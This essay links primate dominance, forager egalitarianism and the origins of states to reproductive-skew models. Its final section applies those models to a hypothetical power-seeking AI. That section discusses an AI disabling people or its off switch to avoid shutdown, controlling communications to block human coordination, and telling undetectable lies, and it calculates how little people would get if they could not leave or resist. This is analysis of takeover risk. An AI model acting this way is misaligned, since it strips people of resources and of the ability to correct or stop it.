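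### Leverage

The primatologist Rebecca Lewis argued in 2002 that dominance is only one kind of power. A dominant animal gets its way by force or the threat of force. Another kind is leverage, which an animal has when it holds something that others want but can't take by force. Food is a poor source of leverage, because a stronger animal can grab it. An egg ready for fertilisation is a better source in species where males can't force females to mate. Skills and information can also give an animal leverage.

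A useful animal has leverage only if it can withhold what it offers, as a female can if she is free to refuse one male and accept another.

Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, examined where females have enough power to win contests with males. They collected 253 studies of 121 species. On average, 47% of all contests between adults were between a male and a female, so the question is not a marginal one. They had counts of wins and losses for 151 populations:

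| Who won contests between the sexes | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Females won more than 90% | 20 | 13% |
| Males won more than 90% | 25 | 17% |
| Neither sex won more than 90% | 106 | 70% |

The last row includes every population in which neither sex won more than 90% of contests, so the sexes were not necessarily equal in those 70% of populations. Females won an average of 92% of contests in species that live in pairs, but only 18% in species that live in groups. The results refute the old view that males nearly always dominate females, but males still usually win in group-living species, whose societies are the most relevant to hierarchies.

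Several findings are consistent with leverage. Females were more often dominant in species where males have difficulty monopolising them. Strict female dominance occurred in 53% of monogamous species but in none of the species where one male typically mates with several females. Females were also more often dominant in species that live in trees, where they can escape more easily, and in species where they are sexually receptive only briefly and so have to resist unwanted males for less time.

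Scarcity may also matter. Females won more often where few were fertile at the same time, which would make sense if males then had to compete for them, as dominants compete for a scarce helper in the bidding game. Huchard and colleagues think other differences between species, such as the number of females in a group, probably complicate this result.

Physical strength explains many of the same patterns. Where the sexes are equal in size, females won a median of 84% of contests. Once males are more than 50% heavier, the balance shifts rapidly towards them. A female as large as her mate can refuse him, but she can also beat him in a fight, and the data can't separate these two sources of power. The study mostly tested one trait at a time, although many of the traits occur together. Ancestry matters too. Strict female dominance is found mainly in lemurs and their relatives, and strict male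 dominance mainly in apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia. However, the main associations with mating system and body size generally held when the researchers left out lemurs.

Alliances among females mattered less than many had expected. Across primates, female dominance was no more common in species where females form coalitions against males. Bonobo females often form them, and they won between 48% and 79% of contests with males, depending on the population. Infants seem to make a difference, since females won more often in species where mothers leave their young in a nest or tree while they feed. A mother carrying an infant has more to lose in a fight, so she may give way to a male she could otherwise resist.

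Males can also exploit that vulnerability to weaken a female's leverage. Female mountain gorillas can move between males, and Sterck and colleagues think the females choose males that protect infants well. But if a group's only male dies, strange males may kill the infants, and the mothers then tend to mate with the killers. The killer can't take a mother's fertility by force, but killing her infant makes her fertile again sooner, and mating with him may protect her next infant.

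## How did human societies move from resisting bosses to obeying despots?

Alliances among female monkeys tend to preserve the ranking. Among many mobile foragers, people who hunt and gather and often move camp, ordinary members of a group instead act together to hold down anyone who tries to rule them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

Boehm thought foragers do have ambition. Teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, give the guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Most people can't expect to become the boss, so they share an interest in having no boss, and they outnumber anyone who wants the job.

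In 1993 Boehm surveyed accounts of foragers in Australia, North America, Africa and Asia. Summers reports that Boehm found sanctions against domineering people everywhere. The sanctions escalated from criticism and ridicule to disobedience, desertion, overthrow, expulsion and killing.

### How foragers stay equal

Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, searched a large database of ethnographies for such practices in four African groups. The Mbuti live in the Congo rainforest, the Hadza in Tanzania, the San in southern Africa, and the Okiek in Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers sorted 543 paragraphs by subject:

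| Group | Moving camp or leaving | Sharing | Enforcing social norms | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 24% | 24% | 72% | 160 |
| Hadza | 48% | 30% | 48% | 33 |
| San | 30% | 36% | 45% | 307 |
| Okiek | 5% | 19% | 30% | 43 |

These figures reflect what anthropologists wrote about, which may differ from how often people did it. The !Kung, a San people, use their word for "chief" to mock people, and a man who has had several successful hunts may stop hunting for a while so that others can get the attention. The Mbuti may refuse meat to someone who behaves badly. People in all four groups can force out a disruptive person, but they rarely do.

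Foragers can also escape a domineering campmate by moving to another camp, with little loss of property. In most skew models, a subordinate that leaves has to breed alone, but foragers can leave together, which may leave a would-be chief alone while the others keep most of the benefits of living in a group.

The Okiek differ from the other three. Men inherit beehives and livestock, family lines own rights to what certain tracts of land produce, and the ethnographies describe fewer levelling practices. Some !Kung changed in a similar way after they settled, developing centralised leadership and differences in wealth. Settling made it harder to walk away from a leader, but it also brought stored food and competition for territory, so we can't attribute the change to lost mobility alone.

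### Why weapons might have made resistance cheap

Chimpanzees gang up on one another too, so Boehm has to explain why human coalitions became so effective. He points to hunting weapons, which made it quick and fairly safe to kill even a much stronger man. He thinks big-game hunting, language and larger brains also contributed, and that the move towards equality began at least 100,000 years ago.

Paul Bingham argued in 1999 that weapons were central to how people resisted bullies. Punishing a bully benefits everyone, but the punisher risks injury, so each person would rather leave it to someone else. Weapons that kill from a distance reduce that risk because many people can attack at once. Suppose a strong man can injure one attacker before the others overcome him. If only two can get close enough to hit him, each has a 50% chance of being injured. If ten can throw spears, each has a 10% chance,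 and the fight will probably be shorter.

In terms of the skew models, weapons increase subordinates' chance of winning a fight for control, so a dominant has to concede more to keep the peace. The models usually consider a single subordinate's chance of winning, whereas Bingham's argument is about groups. It depends on people being able to agree on a target and trust one another to attack, which language helps them do.

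The argument is plausible but hard to test, because archaeologists can date spear points more easily than they can establish when people conspired. Weapons also help whoever can organise their use, and a chief with armed followers can do that very well.

### Were early foragers really equal?

Boehm and Bingham use recent foragers to infer how people lived tens of thousands of years ago. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that recent foragers are a poor guide to that period. Farmers and states had already taken over rich river valleys such as the Nile, where foragers might have lived in larger and less equal communities. The foragers that anthropologists studied also dealt extensively with their farming neighbours. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories by trading with farmers.

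Outside rule may have produced some of the equality that anthropologists recorded. Before Tswana headmen took control of !Kung territory in the 1920s, !Kung leaders seem to have held hereditary positions, and one observer wrote in 1928 that they had considerable influence. Elsewhere, some groups may have become mobile partly to escape political domination, in which case their mobility isn't evidence of how people lived before despotism.

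Singh and Glowacki review evidence from 34 regions and find many foragers who lived in large, settled or stratified communities, typically where food was dense, rich and predictable. They think such societies existed throughout the Late Pleistocene, from about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago, because people at 27 Middle Stone Age sites used similar environments. The inference from environment to social structure is the weakest step in their argument, since living beside a rich shoreline doesn't prove that a group had a chief.

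*Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* proposes that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons, which might explain the grand burials archaeologists sometimes find from that time.

Even the most equal foraging societies have some inequality. *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* (Cheng, 2019) notes that people with valued skills gain informal rank and more say in decisions. They can't force anyone to obey, though, so they lose their influence if others stop following them. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) traces relative equality to self-interest, especially people's concern for their own status, autonomy and access to food. On this view, people have to work constantly to maintain equality, as Boehm also thought.

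These criticisms weaken the story that everyone was equal until farming began, but they do less to weaken the claim about conditions. Inequality among foragers seems to have been most common in places worth staying in and defending, as we would expect from the skew models.

### Nowhere to flee

States appeared independently in several parts of the world, and most of their subjects could not overthrow them or get away. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, set out to explain why this happened in some farming regions and not in others. His answer, circumscription, is that people were hemmed in. He describes the process in the valleys of coastal Peru, each of which has mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides:

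1. Farming villages grow and split until they have filled the good land in the valley.
2. People farm more intensively and build terraces and irrigation, but the population grows faster than the supply of land.
3. Villages that used to fight for revenge or prestige now fight for land.
4. A defeated village has nowhere to go. If the victors let it stay, it has to pay tribute and accept their rule.
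5. The winners become chiefdoms, which conquer one another until one of them controls the whole valley and has become a state.
6. The strongest valleys then conquer the weaker ones. In Peru, this ended with the Inca empire.

In the Amazon basin, villages fought just as readily, but they were often 10 or 15 miles apart, with usable forest between them. Losers could move away and farm about as well as before. War therefore spread people out, and most villages remained independent. Amazonian villages often split before they reached 100 people and seldom grew beyond 200, while those on the Peruvian coast may have averaged more than 300.

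How much a victor can take from a village depends on how much the villagers could produce if they fled. Suppose a village produces 100 baskets of food on its own land. If it could produce 90 after fleeing, a victor who demands more than 10 will lose his subjects. If it could produce only 20, he can demand up to 80, provided the villagers can survive on what is left. This is the concession model applied to villages instead of animals, with flight as the outside option.

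Carneiro also argues that conquered villages produced surplus food because rulers demanded tribute. Many scholars had thought the reverse, that farming produced a surplus, which then supported rulers and specialists. But Amazonian farmers produced no surplus until Europeans arrived who wanted to trade for it, so they had been able to grow more and had seen no reason to.

Some chiefdoms arose in places with no obvious barriers. In the 1500s, chiefs ruled many villages along the Amazon River, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. Carneiro explains such cases by what he calls resource concentration. He argues that the riverbank had plenty of fish and turtles and soil that floods renewed every year, so people could leave for the forest but would live much worse there.

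Neighbours can also keep people from moving away, which is called social circumscription. Carneiro took the idea from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages near the centre of the territory were closer together and harder to relocate. They were also larger, fought more and had stronger headmen.

These two additions let the theory cover many more cases but make it harder to refute, because nearly every early state had a desert, a fertile river or crowded neighbours.

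### Did conquest create the first chiefdoms?

Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, raise a more basic objection. Carneiro's chain works only if villages try to rule the people they defeat. They compared the aims of warfare in 166 societies, grouped by the number of levels of government above the local community:

| Levels above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land to use | Fought for plunder |
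|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Only one of the 72 societies made up of independent communities fought to subjugate others. Such communities mostly raided for plunder, and when farmers took land, they often killed the men and captured the women. Zinkina and colleagues conclude that political centralisation leads to wars of conquest more than it results from them.

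The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a village that conquers its neighbours stops being an independent community and would appear in the second row. But the second row also counts against Carneiro, because only five of the 43 simple chiefdoms fought to subjugate anyone. If conquest had created most of them, one would expect more of them to keep attempting it.

The New Guinea Highlands are another difficult case. People have farmed there for five or six thousand years, the area is densely populated, and terrain and neighbours make it hard to leave. Wars were frequent, yet no chiefdoms seem to have formed, so the difficulty of leaving was evidently not enough to produce a ruler.

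The Amazon's open land may also have been unusual. Zinkina and colleagues point out that European diseases and colonial wars had killed much of the region's population long before Carneiro worked there. In most of the preindustrial world, someone already controlled every piece of valuable land. If nearly everyone was circumscribed, circumscription can't explain why only some regions developed states.

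*Early State Formation* rejects Carneiro's theory altogether. It criticizes the theory for making sweeping claims from little data, and reports that the earliest states in Mexico and China did not arise in the regions he named.

Carneiro later changed his account of the first step, proposing that villages under threat form an alliance and accept a war leader. He gives up his powers when the fighting stops, but each war leaves him with a little more, and eventually he refuses to step down. Zinkina and colleagues find this more convincing and argue that it works just as well without circumscription. But it seems to work less well without it, because a village that can easily move away has less need of an alliance and can also leave a war leader who won't step down. The ability to leave may do less to stop a leader gaining power than to limit what he can do with it afterwards.

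### Despotism as reproductive skew

In Summers's reading, Carneiro's deserts, mountains and occupied land are the ecological constraints of skew theory, because they lower the outside option.

Summers also argues that farming raised the output of groups, which in the concession model reduces the share that subordinates need in order to stay. Farming also gave people land to inherit. A younger relative may accept almost nothing now for a good chance of a large estate later, as subordinate animals do when they queue for a territory. In medieval Europe, families that left everything to the eldest son produced many nobles without a position, whom they sent to fight abroad or into the church.

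Kinship is a less certain part of the argument. Most skew models predict more inequality among relatives, and chiefs were often at the centre of large kin networks. But Summers found no study comparing skew between human groups of kin and groups of non-kin.

People can also deliberately make leaving dangerous. Summers cites a model by Bernard Crespi and Jennifer Ragsdale in which dominants punish subordinates that try to leave, which makes stable skew possible under a much wider range of conditions. Human rulers had many ways to do this, including serfdom and slavery, so subordinates' prospects outside the group are sometimes poor because of the dominant rather than the landscape.

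Summers offers this as a synthesis and supports it mostly with examples. The examples show that skew theory can describe the history, but not that the theory would have predicted it.

### How free people could end up under a despot

Theories based on force don't easily explain how despots first gained power, because foragers who could stop bullies should have done so before any bully became powerful enough to hire soldiers. If people instead followed leaders for the benefits of leadership, it is hard to explain why they later obeyed despots, since people who are free to choose should drop a leader who exploits them.

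Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition*, combine the two in a computer simulation. People live on 50 patches of land. Some prefer to have a leader and others don't, and those who want one get a leader chosen at random from among them. Each group then tries to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. The chance of success is

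*e*^(−*gn*)

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *g* measures how quickly coordination breaks down as the group grows. In the main simulations, *g* is 0.01 with a leader. Without one, it is 0.1 if leaders make a large difference and 0.02 if they make a small one:

| People in the group | With a leader | No leader, large difference | No leader, small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% | 67% |
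| 40 | 67% | 2% | 45% |
| 80 | 45% | Below 0.1% | 20% |

The leader keeps a fraction *z* of any surplus and uses it to have more children. The rest lets the group support more people. Children inherit their parents' preferences, with occasional random changes, so preferences that lead to more children spread.

The table shows why people might follow a greedy leader. In a group of 20 where leaders make a large difference, followers succeed about six times as often as people without a leader, so they get more surplus on average as long as the leader keeps less than about 83% of it. Where leaders make little difference, that limit is only 18%. In the simulations, a preference for leaders spread only where leaders made a large difference.

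How much of the surplus leaders keep depends on whether followers can leave. A follower's child leaves if the leader keeps more than the child will tolerate, and some who leave die on the way. When no one died leaving, followers came to tolerate little, and leaders had to share most of the surplus to keep them. When one in five died, followers came to tolerate much more, and leaders took much more.

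Population growth then made the change hard to reverse. In one set of simulations, groups without leaders levelled off at about 40 people, while groups with leaders reached about 80. These larger groups crowded out anyone on the same land who tried to live without a leader. When the surplus couldn't support extra people, hierarchy still appeared but soon collapsed. The first followers might therefore have been better off with a leader, while their descendants stayed because living without one was no longer possible.

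Some evidence supports such crowding. Powers and Lehmann cite estimates that foragers usually lived at densities below 0.1 people per square mile, early farmers without irrigation at about 4, and early farmers with irrigation at between 6 and 25.

The model represents resistance only indirectly, by limiting how many extra children a leader can have. Powers and Lehmann expect this limit to be low where followers can form coalitions. When they raised it without making it harder for followers to leave, leaders kept more of the surplus. So the model has rough counterparts to all three conditions in skew theory, but it reverses one of them. Its followers need the leader to produce a surplus, whereas in most skew models the dominant benefits from a helper.

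The model shows that equal groups could become despotic by small steps, without an army at the start, but it can't show that this happened. Its followers never join together to remove a leader, as Boehm's foragers do, and it assumes that leaders help. Archaeology (2014) reports that Boehm told Science there are good descriptions of "before" and "after" but none of the transition itself.

*From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy* describes a rival model in which hierarchy spreads, even if nobody is trapped, because large groups reach decisions more easily when some members have more influence than others. This may explain why people accept leaders, but it doesn't explain why some leaders became despots.

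### Grain, canals and cavalry

Three recent studies test other explanations with historical data. In *The Origin of the State*, Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) argue that hierarchy depended on how easily a ruler could take the crop. Cereals ripen at a predictable time and farmers have to store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Roots such as cassava can stay in the ground until needed, and they rot soon after harvest. Using several datasets that span millennia, they find that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect.

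This is a serious challenge to Carneiro's main comparison. Manioc (cassava) was a staple in much of the Amazon, so villages there may have stayed independent both because their food was hard to tax and because they could flee. The two explanations are compatible, since a ruler can't live off subjects who run away or whose food he can't find. In 1997 the economic historian Robert Allen had already attributed the pharaohs' power to both the deserts around the Nile and crops that could be stored.

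Allen later found evidence that government had a more cooperative beginning. In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied what happened in southern Iraq when rivers changed course. Farmers who lost their river needed canals, which a household could hardly build alone, and their land was worth less to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Governments should therefore have appeared in such places if they began as a way to cooperate, and avoided them if they began as a way to extract wealth. The study finds that after a river moved away, people were more likely to form a state, build canals and pay tribute.

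Since river shifts don't depend on politics, this study is better evidence about causes than a comparison of Peru with the Amazon. It counts against the idea that the first governments were simply the victors in a war over land. It also supports part of an older theory, rejected by Carneiro, that irrigation gave rise to the state. Carneiro objected that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico came before large-scale irrigation, but the canals in this study could be local.

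The result doesn't rule out that the difficulty of leaving mattered later. A farmer who depends on a shared canal has more to lose by leaving than one who could water his fields from the river. A government that people formed to build the canal could therefore become harder to escape once the canal was built, much as in Powers and Lehmann's model.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) is the broadest test. Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to compare 17 possible causes of growth in the size and complexity of states. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. This fits theories that emphasise war better than those that emphasise public works. However, the study explains size and complexity rather than despotism, and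 a large state need not be more despotic than a small one.

These studies make it unlikely that the first states arose mainly because people couldn't leave. They don't rule out the narrower claim that rulers take more from people who can't leave, because none of them measures how rulers' treatment of their subjects depended on how hard it was to leave.

### Who had the weapons?

Spears and bows may have helped ordinary people control the strong, but later weapons often helped the strong control ordinary people. Summers predicts that inequality will rise when weapons are expensive, need rare materials or take years to master, because a small elite can then monopolise them, and fall when weapons are cheap and easy to use.

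Bronze fits the first half of the prediction. Making it required rare materials and specialist smiths, and trained men in bronze armour had little to fear from people without it. In Bronze Age Denmark, chiefs controlled both the metal trade and the smiths. In Shang China, rulers monopolised bronze weapons while peasants worked the fields with stone tools. Medieval knights had a similar advantage, because their horses, armour and training were extremely expensive.

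Iron ore is much more common than the materials for bronze, and cheap iron weapons seem to have made ancient Greek society more equal. In England, peasants had more rights than those on the continent while the longbow could still pierce armour, but inequality rose again once armour improved.

Even a cheap weapon that is easy to make will make a society more equal only if the rulers fail to restrict it. Early Chinese governments monopolised iron production, and inequality there remained high. Between 1500 and 1650, elites in parts of Europe kept firearms to themselves and used them to maintain their power.

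Summers chose these cases to illustrate the idea, and other things changed at the same time. The anthropologist Keith Otterbein compared 50 societies and found that centralised ones were more likely to have professional soldiers and body armour, but centralised governments can also afford them more easily.

Rulers weakened coalitions as well as disarming them. Noble families helped one another against the peasants, controlled peasants' marriages and kin ties, and used spies. Summers cites the political scientist John Kautsky, who observed that rebellion was virtually unknown when the European aristocracy was most powerful. The lack of rebellion is no evidence that people were content, because open conflict can be rarest where one side has no chance of winning, as in monkey groups where subordinates avoid food they expect to lose.

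### Rulers and their children

If human despotism resembles the animal kind, despots should have had more children. The anthropologist Laura Betzig tested this in 1986 by comparing cultures. She found that in societies with more levels of hierarchy, elites were better able to tax commoners and kill them with impunity. More despotic rulers also had greater reproductive success. In a later study of the first six civilisations, she described emperors with access to thousands of women and nobles with access to hundreds, while many poor men had no wife. Rulers often had only one official wife, which kept the inheritance together by limiting the number of legitimate heirs.

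Yet humans as a whole are not a high-skew species. Ross, Hooper and colleagues found that reproductive success is less unequal among men than among males of most other mammals, and that inequality also differs less between the sexes. They attribute this partly to how common monogamy is and to how few men have many wives, even where having several is allowed. In polygynous societies, however, reproductive success is more unequal among women, on average, than among females of other polygynous mammals.

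The two findings can both be true, because a society can be brutally despotic and still have low reproductive skew. An emperor with 500 children is only one man among millions. Suppose there are a million men, and the others average four children each, with only chance differences between them. The emperor then raises the index *M* by about 0.015. That is less than the difference in *M* between four females with 5, 4, 2 and 1 young and four females with equal numbers of young.

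Borgerhoff Mulder (2024) writes in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* that the general understanding of how reproductive success varies among men and women is surprisingly limited. Early work concentrated on men and mostly neglected competition among women. Reproductive success varies more among men than among women in many populations, including some with strict monogamy, so a difference between the sexes doesn't by itself indicate despotism.

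### Why did despotism decline?

Kings with harems and the power to kill at will are now rare. The leading evolutionary explanation comes from Richard Alexander, whose argument about leaving inspired the first skew models. He proposed that when wars between states became frequent and intense, rulers needed commoners to fight hard and had to grant them more rights in return, including rules that limited each man to one wife. States that refused were more likely to lose these wars.

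The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made a similar argument using what he called the military participation ratio, the proportion of the population that serves in war. The ratio is low when a few armoured nobles decide battles, which leaves commoners with little to bargain with, and high when armies need masses of riflemen. But mass armies both make commoners useful to the ruler and give them weapons and training, and it is hard to tell from the history which of these won people their rights.

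War can also make societies more hierarchical. Summers lists several comparisons in which societies that fought more were more stratified, and one in which they shared power less. War makes people more willing to accept authority and makes it harder for them to move to another group. Its effect seems to depend on who does the fighting, so the frequency of war alone is a poor predictor of hierarchy.

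Economic change may have helped too. Skilled specialists are hard to replace, which gives rulers a reason to treat them better. People can also flee with their wealth if it is in money that other countries accept, whereas a farmer can't take his field with him. Summers suggests both effects but notes that skew theorists have hardly studied them.

Modern states also give people an alternative to leaving. In Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, Powers compares democracy with the easy exits in his model, since voters can remove a leader instead of moving away from him. They keep their homes, their land and one another, as foragers did when they deserted a bully. Elections are a less secure protection than geography, however, because a leader may find it hard to change the terrain but can cancel an election. People then need another way to remove him.

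## What do the models predict for people who can neither leave nor resist an AI?

In the skew models, a subordinate is worst off when it can neither leave nor resist. People could end up in that position if a dominance-driven AI became far more capable than they are and controlled most of what they live on. Such an AI, which is hypothetical, would want to rank above people as an end in itself, as some people and animals seem to.

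Several researchers take seriously the broader danger that an AI might take power from people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks it is only a matter of time before AI becomes power-hungry enough to threaten people, according to Fortune (2025). Hinton also thinks AI will be too smart to remain submissive, according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that a future superintelligent AI could disempower humanity if it wanted to, and he thinks this would probably end in human extinction.

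Others dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

### Where would a drive to dominate come from?

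Byrnes studies how to make "brain-like" AI safe. Such a future system would learn and plan much as the human brain does. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, which scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes what the AI comes to want. In people, innate drives play this role, and Byrnes hopes to adapt the ones behind compassion and norm-following. Human social drives also include pleasure in an enemy's suffering and an urge to pick fights, which Byrnes thinks programmers can and should leave out. Status-seeking may be harder to avoid, because he traces it to the same desire for approval that makes people follow norms. An AI that learned to win particular people's approval might lie and cheat to get it. Programmers who copied human drives carelessly could produce an AI that wants admiration, or one that wants submission, which is a different desire.

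### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, and AI systems should not have one because they have no such history. LeCun and Zador point to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

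Evidence from other animals supports them. For example, dominant rhesus macaques are far harsher than dominant Tonkean macaques, and a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain this. But the argument is about what an AI would want by default, so it doesn't rule out a drive for dominance that programmers copy from people by mistake or install on purpose.

The best-known reply is that an AI might seek power as a means to something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it in an online exchange with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Success is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off first, so the expected value of doing nothing about this is 0.99. If the robot can disable the person without any risk,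 the expected value rises to 1, so it disables them, although it has no desire for power and no survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If an attack had a 2% chance of provoking a response that stopped the robot, the robot's expected value would be only 0.98, and it would do better to leave the person alone. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but Zador's version is reassuring only while people can still retaliate.

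LeCun also argued that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that its makers could correct the goal when problems appeared. He gave the example of Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that this proved the opposite, since the company had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of getting the goals right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio added that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous AI anyway.

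LeCun's later design for a brain-inspired AI includes drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes replied that an AI that dislikes running low on power has a reason to secure a supply that people can't cut off. LeCun would also build in empathy and subservience to humans, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, but Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to program such drives.

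In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that no AI could suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields (Park, 2026). Gradual progress would give people more time to react, but people can also lose power gradually, as the followers do in Powers and Lehmann's simulation.

An AI that wants power only as a means might not care about rank at all. The basic skew models' predictions about exit and resistance cover this kind of AI as well as one that values rank for itself. Those predictions depend on what each side could get by leaving or fighting, whatever its motives. The motive could still affect whether the AI has any use for people.

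### What the formulas give

To apply the models to an AI, we can measure output in resources instead of young and set what the AI produces by itself to 1. Then *k* is what the AI and people produce together, and *x* is what people could produce beyond the AI's reach. Relatedness, *r*, is zero, leaving aside any concern for people that programmers manage to build into the AI.

In the concession model, a stranger's share is *x*/*k*. If *k* is 1.5 and *x* is 0.01, people get 0.01, which is 0.7% of the output. If *x* is zero, the AI doesn't have to concede anything.

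A tiny share doesn't have to mean poverty, because *x* is measured against what the AI could produce alone. Suppose that people could live outside its control exactly as they do today, and that the AI could produce 1,000 times as much as they do. Then *x* is 0.001, but the AI would have to leave them as well off as they are now. The dangerous case is when *x* is near zero because people have no land, energy or food that the AI doesn't control. The models then predict that people would get almost nothing, however rich the AI becomes.

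The tug-of-war model gives the subordinate a share of √*b*/(1 + √*b*), which falls slowly as its competitive efficiency, *b*, declines. People who turned effort into gains 10,000 times less efficiently than the AI would still get 1%. But they would have to put almost half of all resources into competing, which is impossible if the AI controls nearly everything.

Suppose instead that people control 1% of the resources and spend all of it on the struggle, so *s* is 0.01. The AI's best reply is

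*d* = √(*bs*(1 − *s*) + *b*²*s*²) − *bs*

which gives these results:

| People's efficiency *b* | Their share if they can spend freely | Their share if they control 1% of resources | What the AI then spends on the struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the AI keeps 99.9% of the output by using a thousandth of the resources. In a more decisive contest, where a small advantage wins nearly everything, people could get even less.

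The AI might also have to concede something to prevent an all-out fight. If people had a 5% chance of shutting it down, and could then produce a fifth of what it could produce alone, fighting would be worth 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, to them. If leaving were also worth 0.01, they would still get only 0.01, because the two incentives aren't added together. Having both options would still help, because people who lost one would keep the protection of the other.

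### What exit and resistance would mean in practice

A forager could leave a bully by walking to another camp. To have an outside option, people facing a powerful AI would need places where they could live without its cooperation, with their own food, energy and means of production. They would also need institutions that the AI doesn't run, such as courts, banks and communications. Distance alone would not help much if the AI could follow them.

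Rival AIs could provide another way out, since people treated badly by one could turn to another, much as a paper wasp can join a different nest. But this works only if the rivals are independent and at least one offers better terms. If the AIs cooperate, or all control the same resources, people gain little from having several.

People can resist an AI if they can switch it off, cut its power, change its goals or defeat it by force. In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also claimed that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue AI would always win if it had similar computing resources. But an AI that already controlled most computers could deny its opponent those resources. Zador suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the machines they guard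 against. Russell called this "terrifying", and Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would have weapons and might have the wrong goals too.

An off switch has a similar drawback. It gives people leverage, but it also gives the AI a reason to disable the switch or the people who could use it, as the coffee example shows. Zador pointed out that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around the switch instead of killing anyone, but Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off should also be avoided. Dominant gobies similarly act to remove the threat from large subordinates. A threat protects the weaker side only if the stronger side can't easily remove it first, so people would need secure ways to leave or resist before an AI became dominant.

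They would also have to act together, as Boehm's foragers did against would-be bosses. An AI that controlled communications could make that very difficult, even if people collectively still had the means to stop the AI.

### Would an AI stay honest if nobody could catch it?

If people could neither leave nor resist an AI, their treatment would depend on what it wanted. Byrnes writes a dialogue between his pessimistic and optimistic sides about whether human-like honesty and norm-following would survive such an imbalance of power.

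The pessimist thinks that good behaviour depends on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. Suppose a lie would gain a person 1 and exposure would lose them 100. Honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 1%. A superintelligent AI could come up with lies that nobody would ever detect. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can shame one another, but it would not restrain a far more powerful AI. If the AI still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

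The optimist answers that people also take pride in their own virtues. Someone may want to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who can't catch them misbehaving or reward them. Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right, although it makes them think less of him. A simple fear of disapproval would not produce this pattern. He seems most afraid of failing to be the honest person he thinks he is.

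The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with reality, and that people start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". The optimist also suggests that programmers might be able to adjust whatever makes people need such contact. The pessimist doubts it, and they leave the question open.

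Byrnes concludes that motives can hold up under extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of setup. He is wary of training an AI to win the approval of people it admires, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start from something the AI would enjoy anyway. If it disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding, it might come to admire others who seek the truth, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. He admits that this sounds convoluted and that he has no proof it would work.

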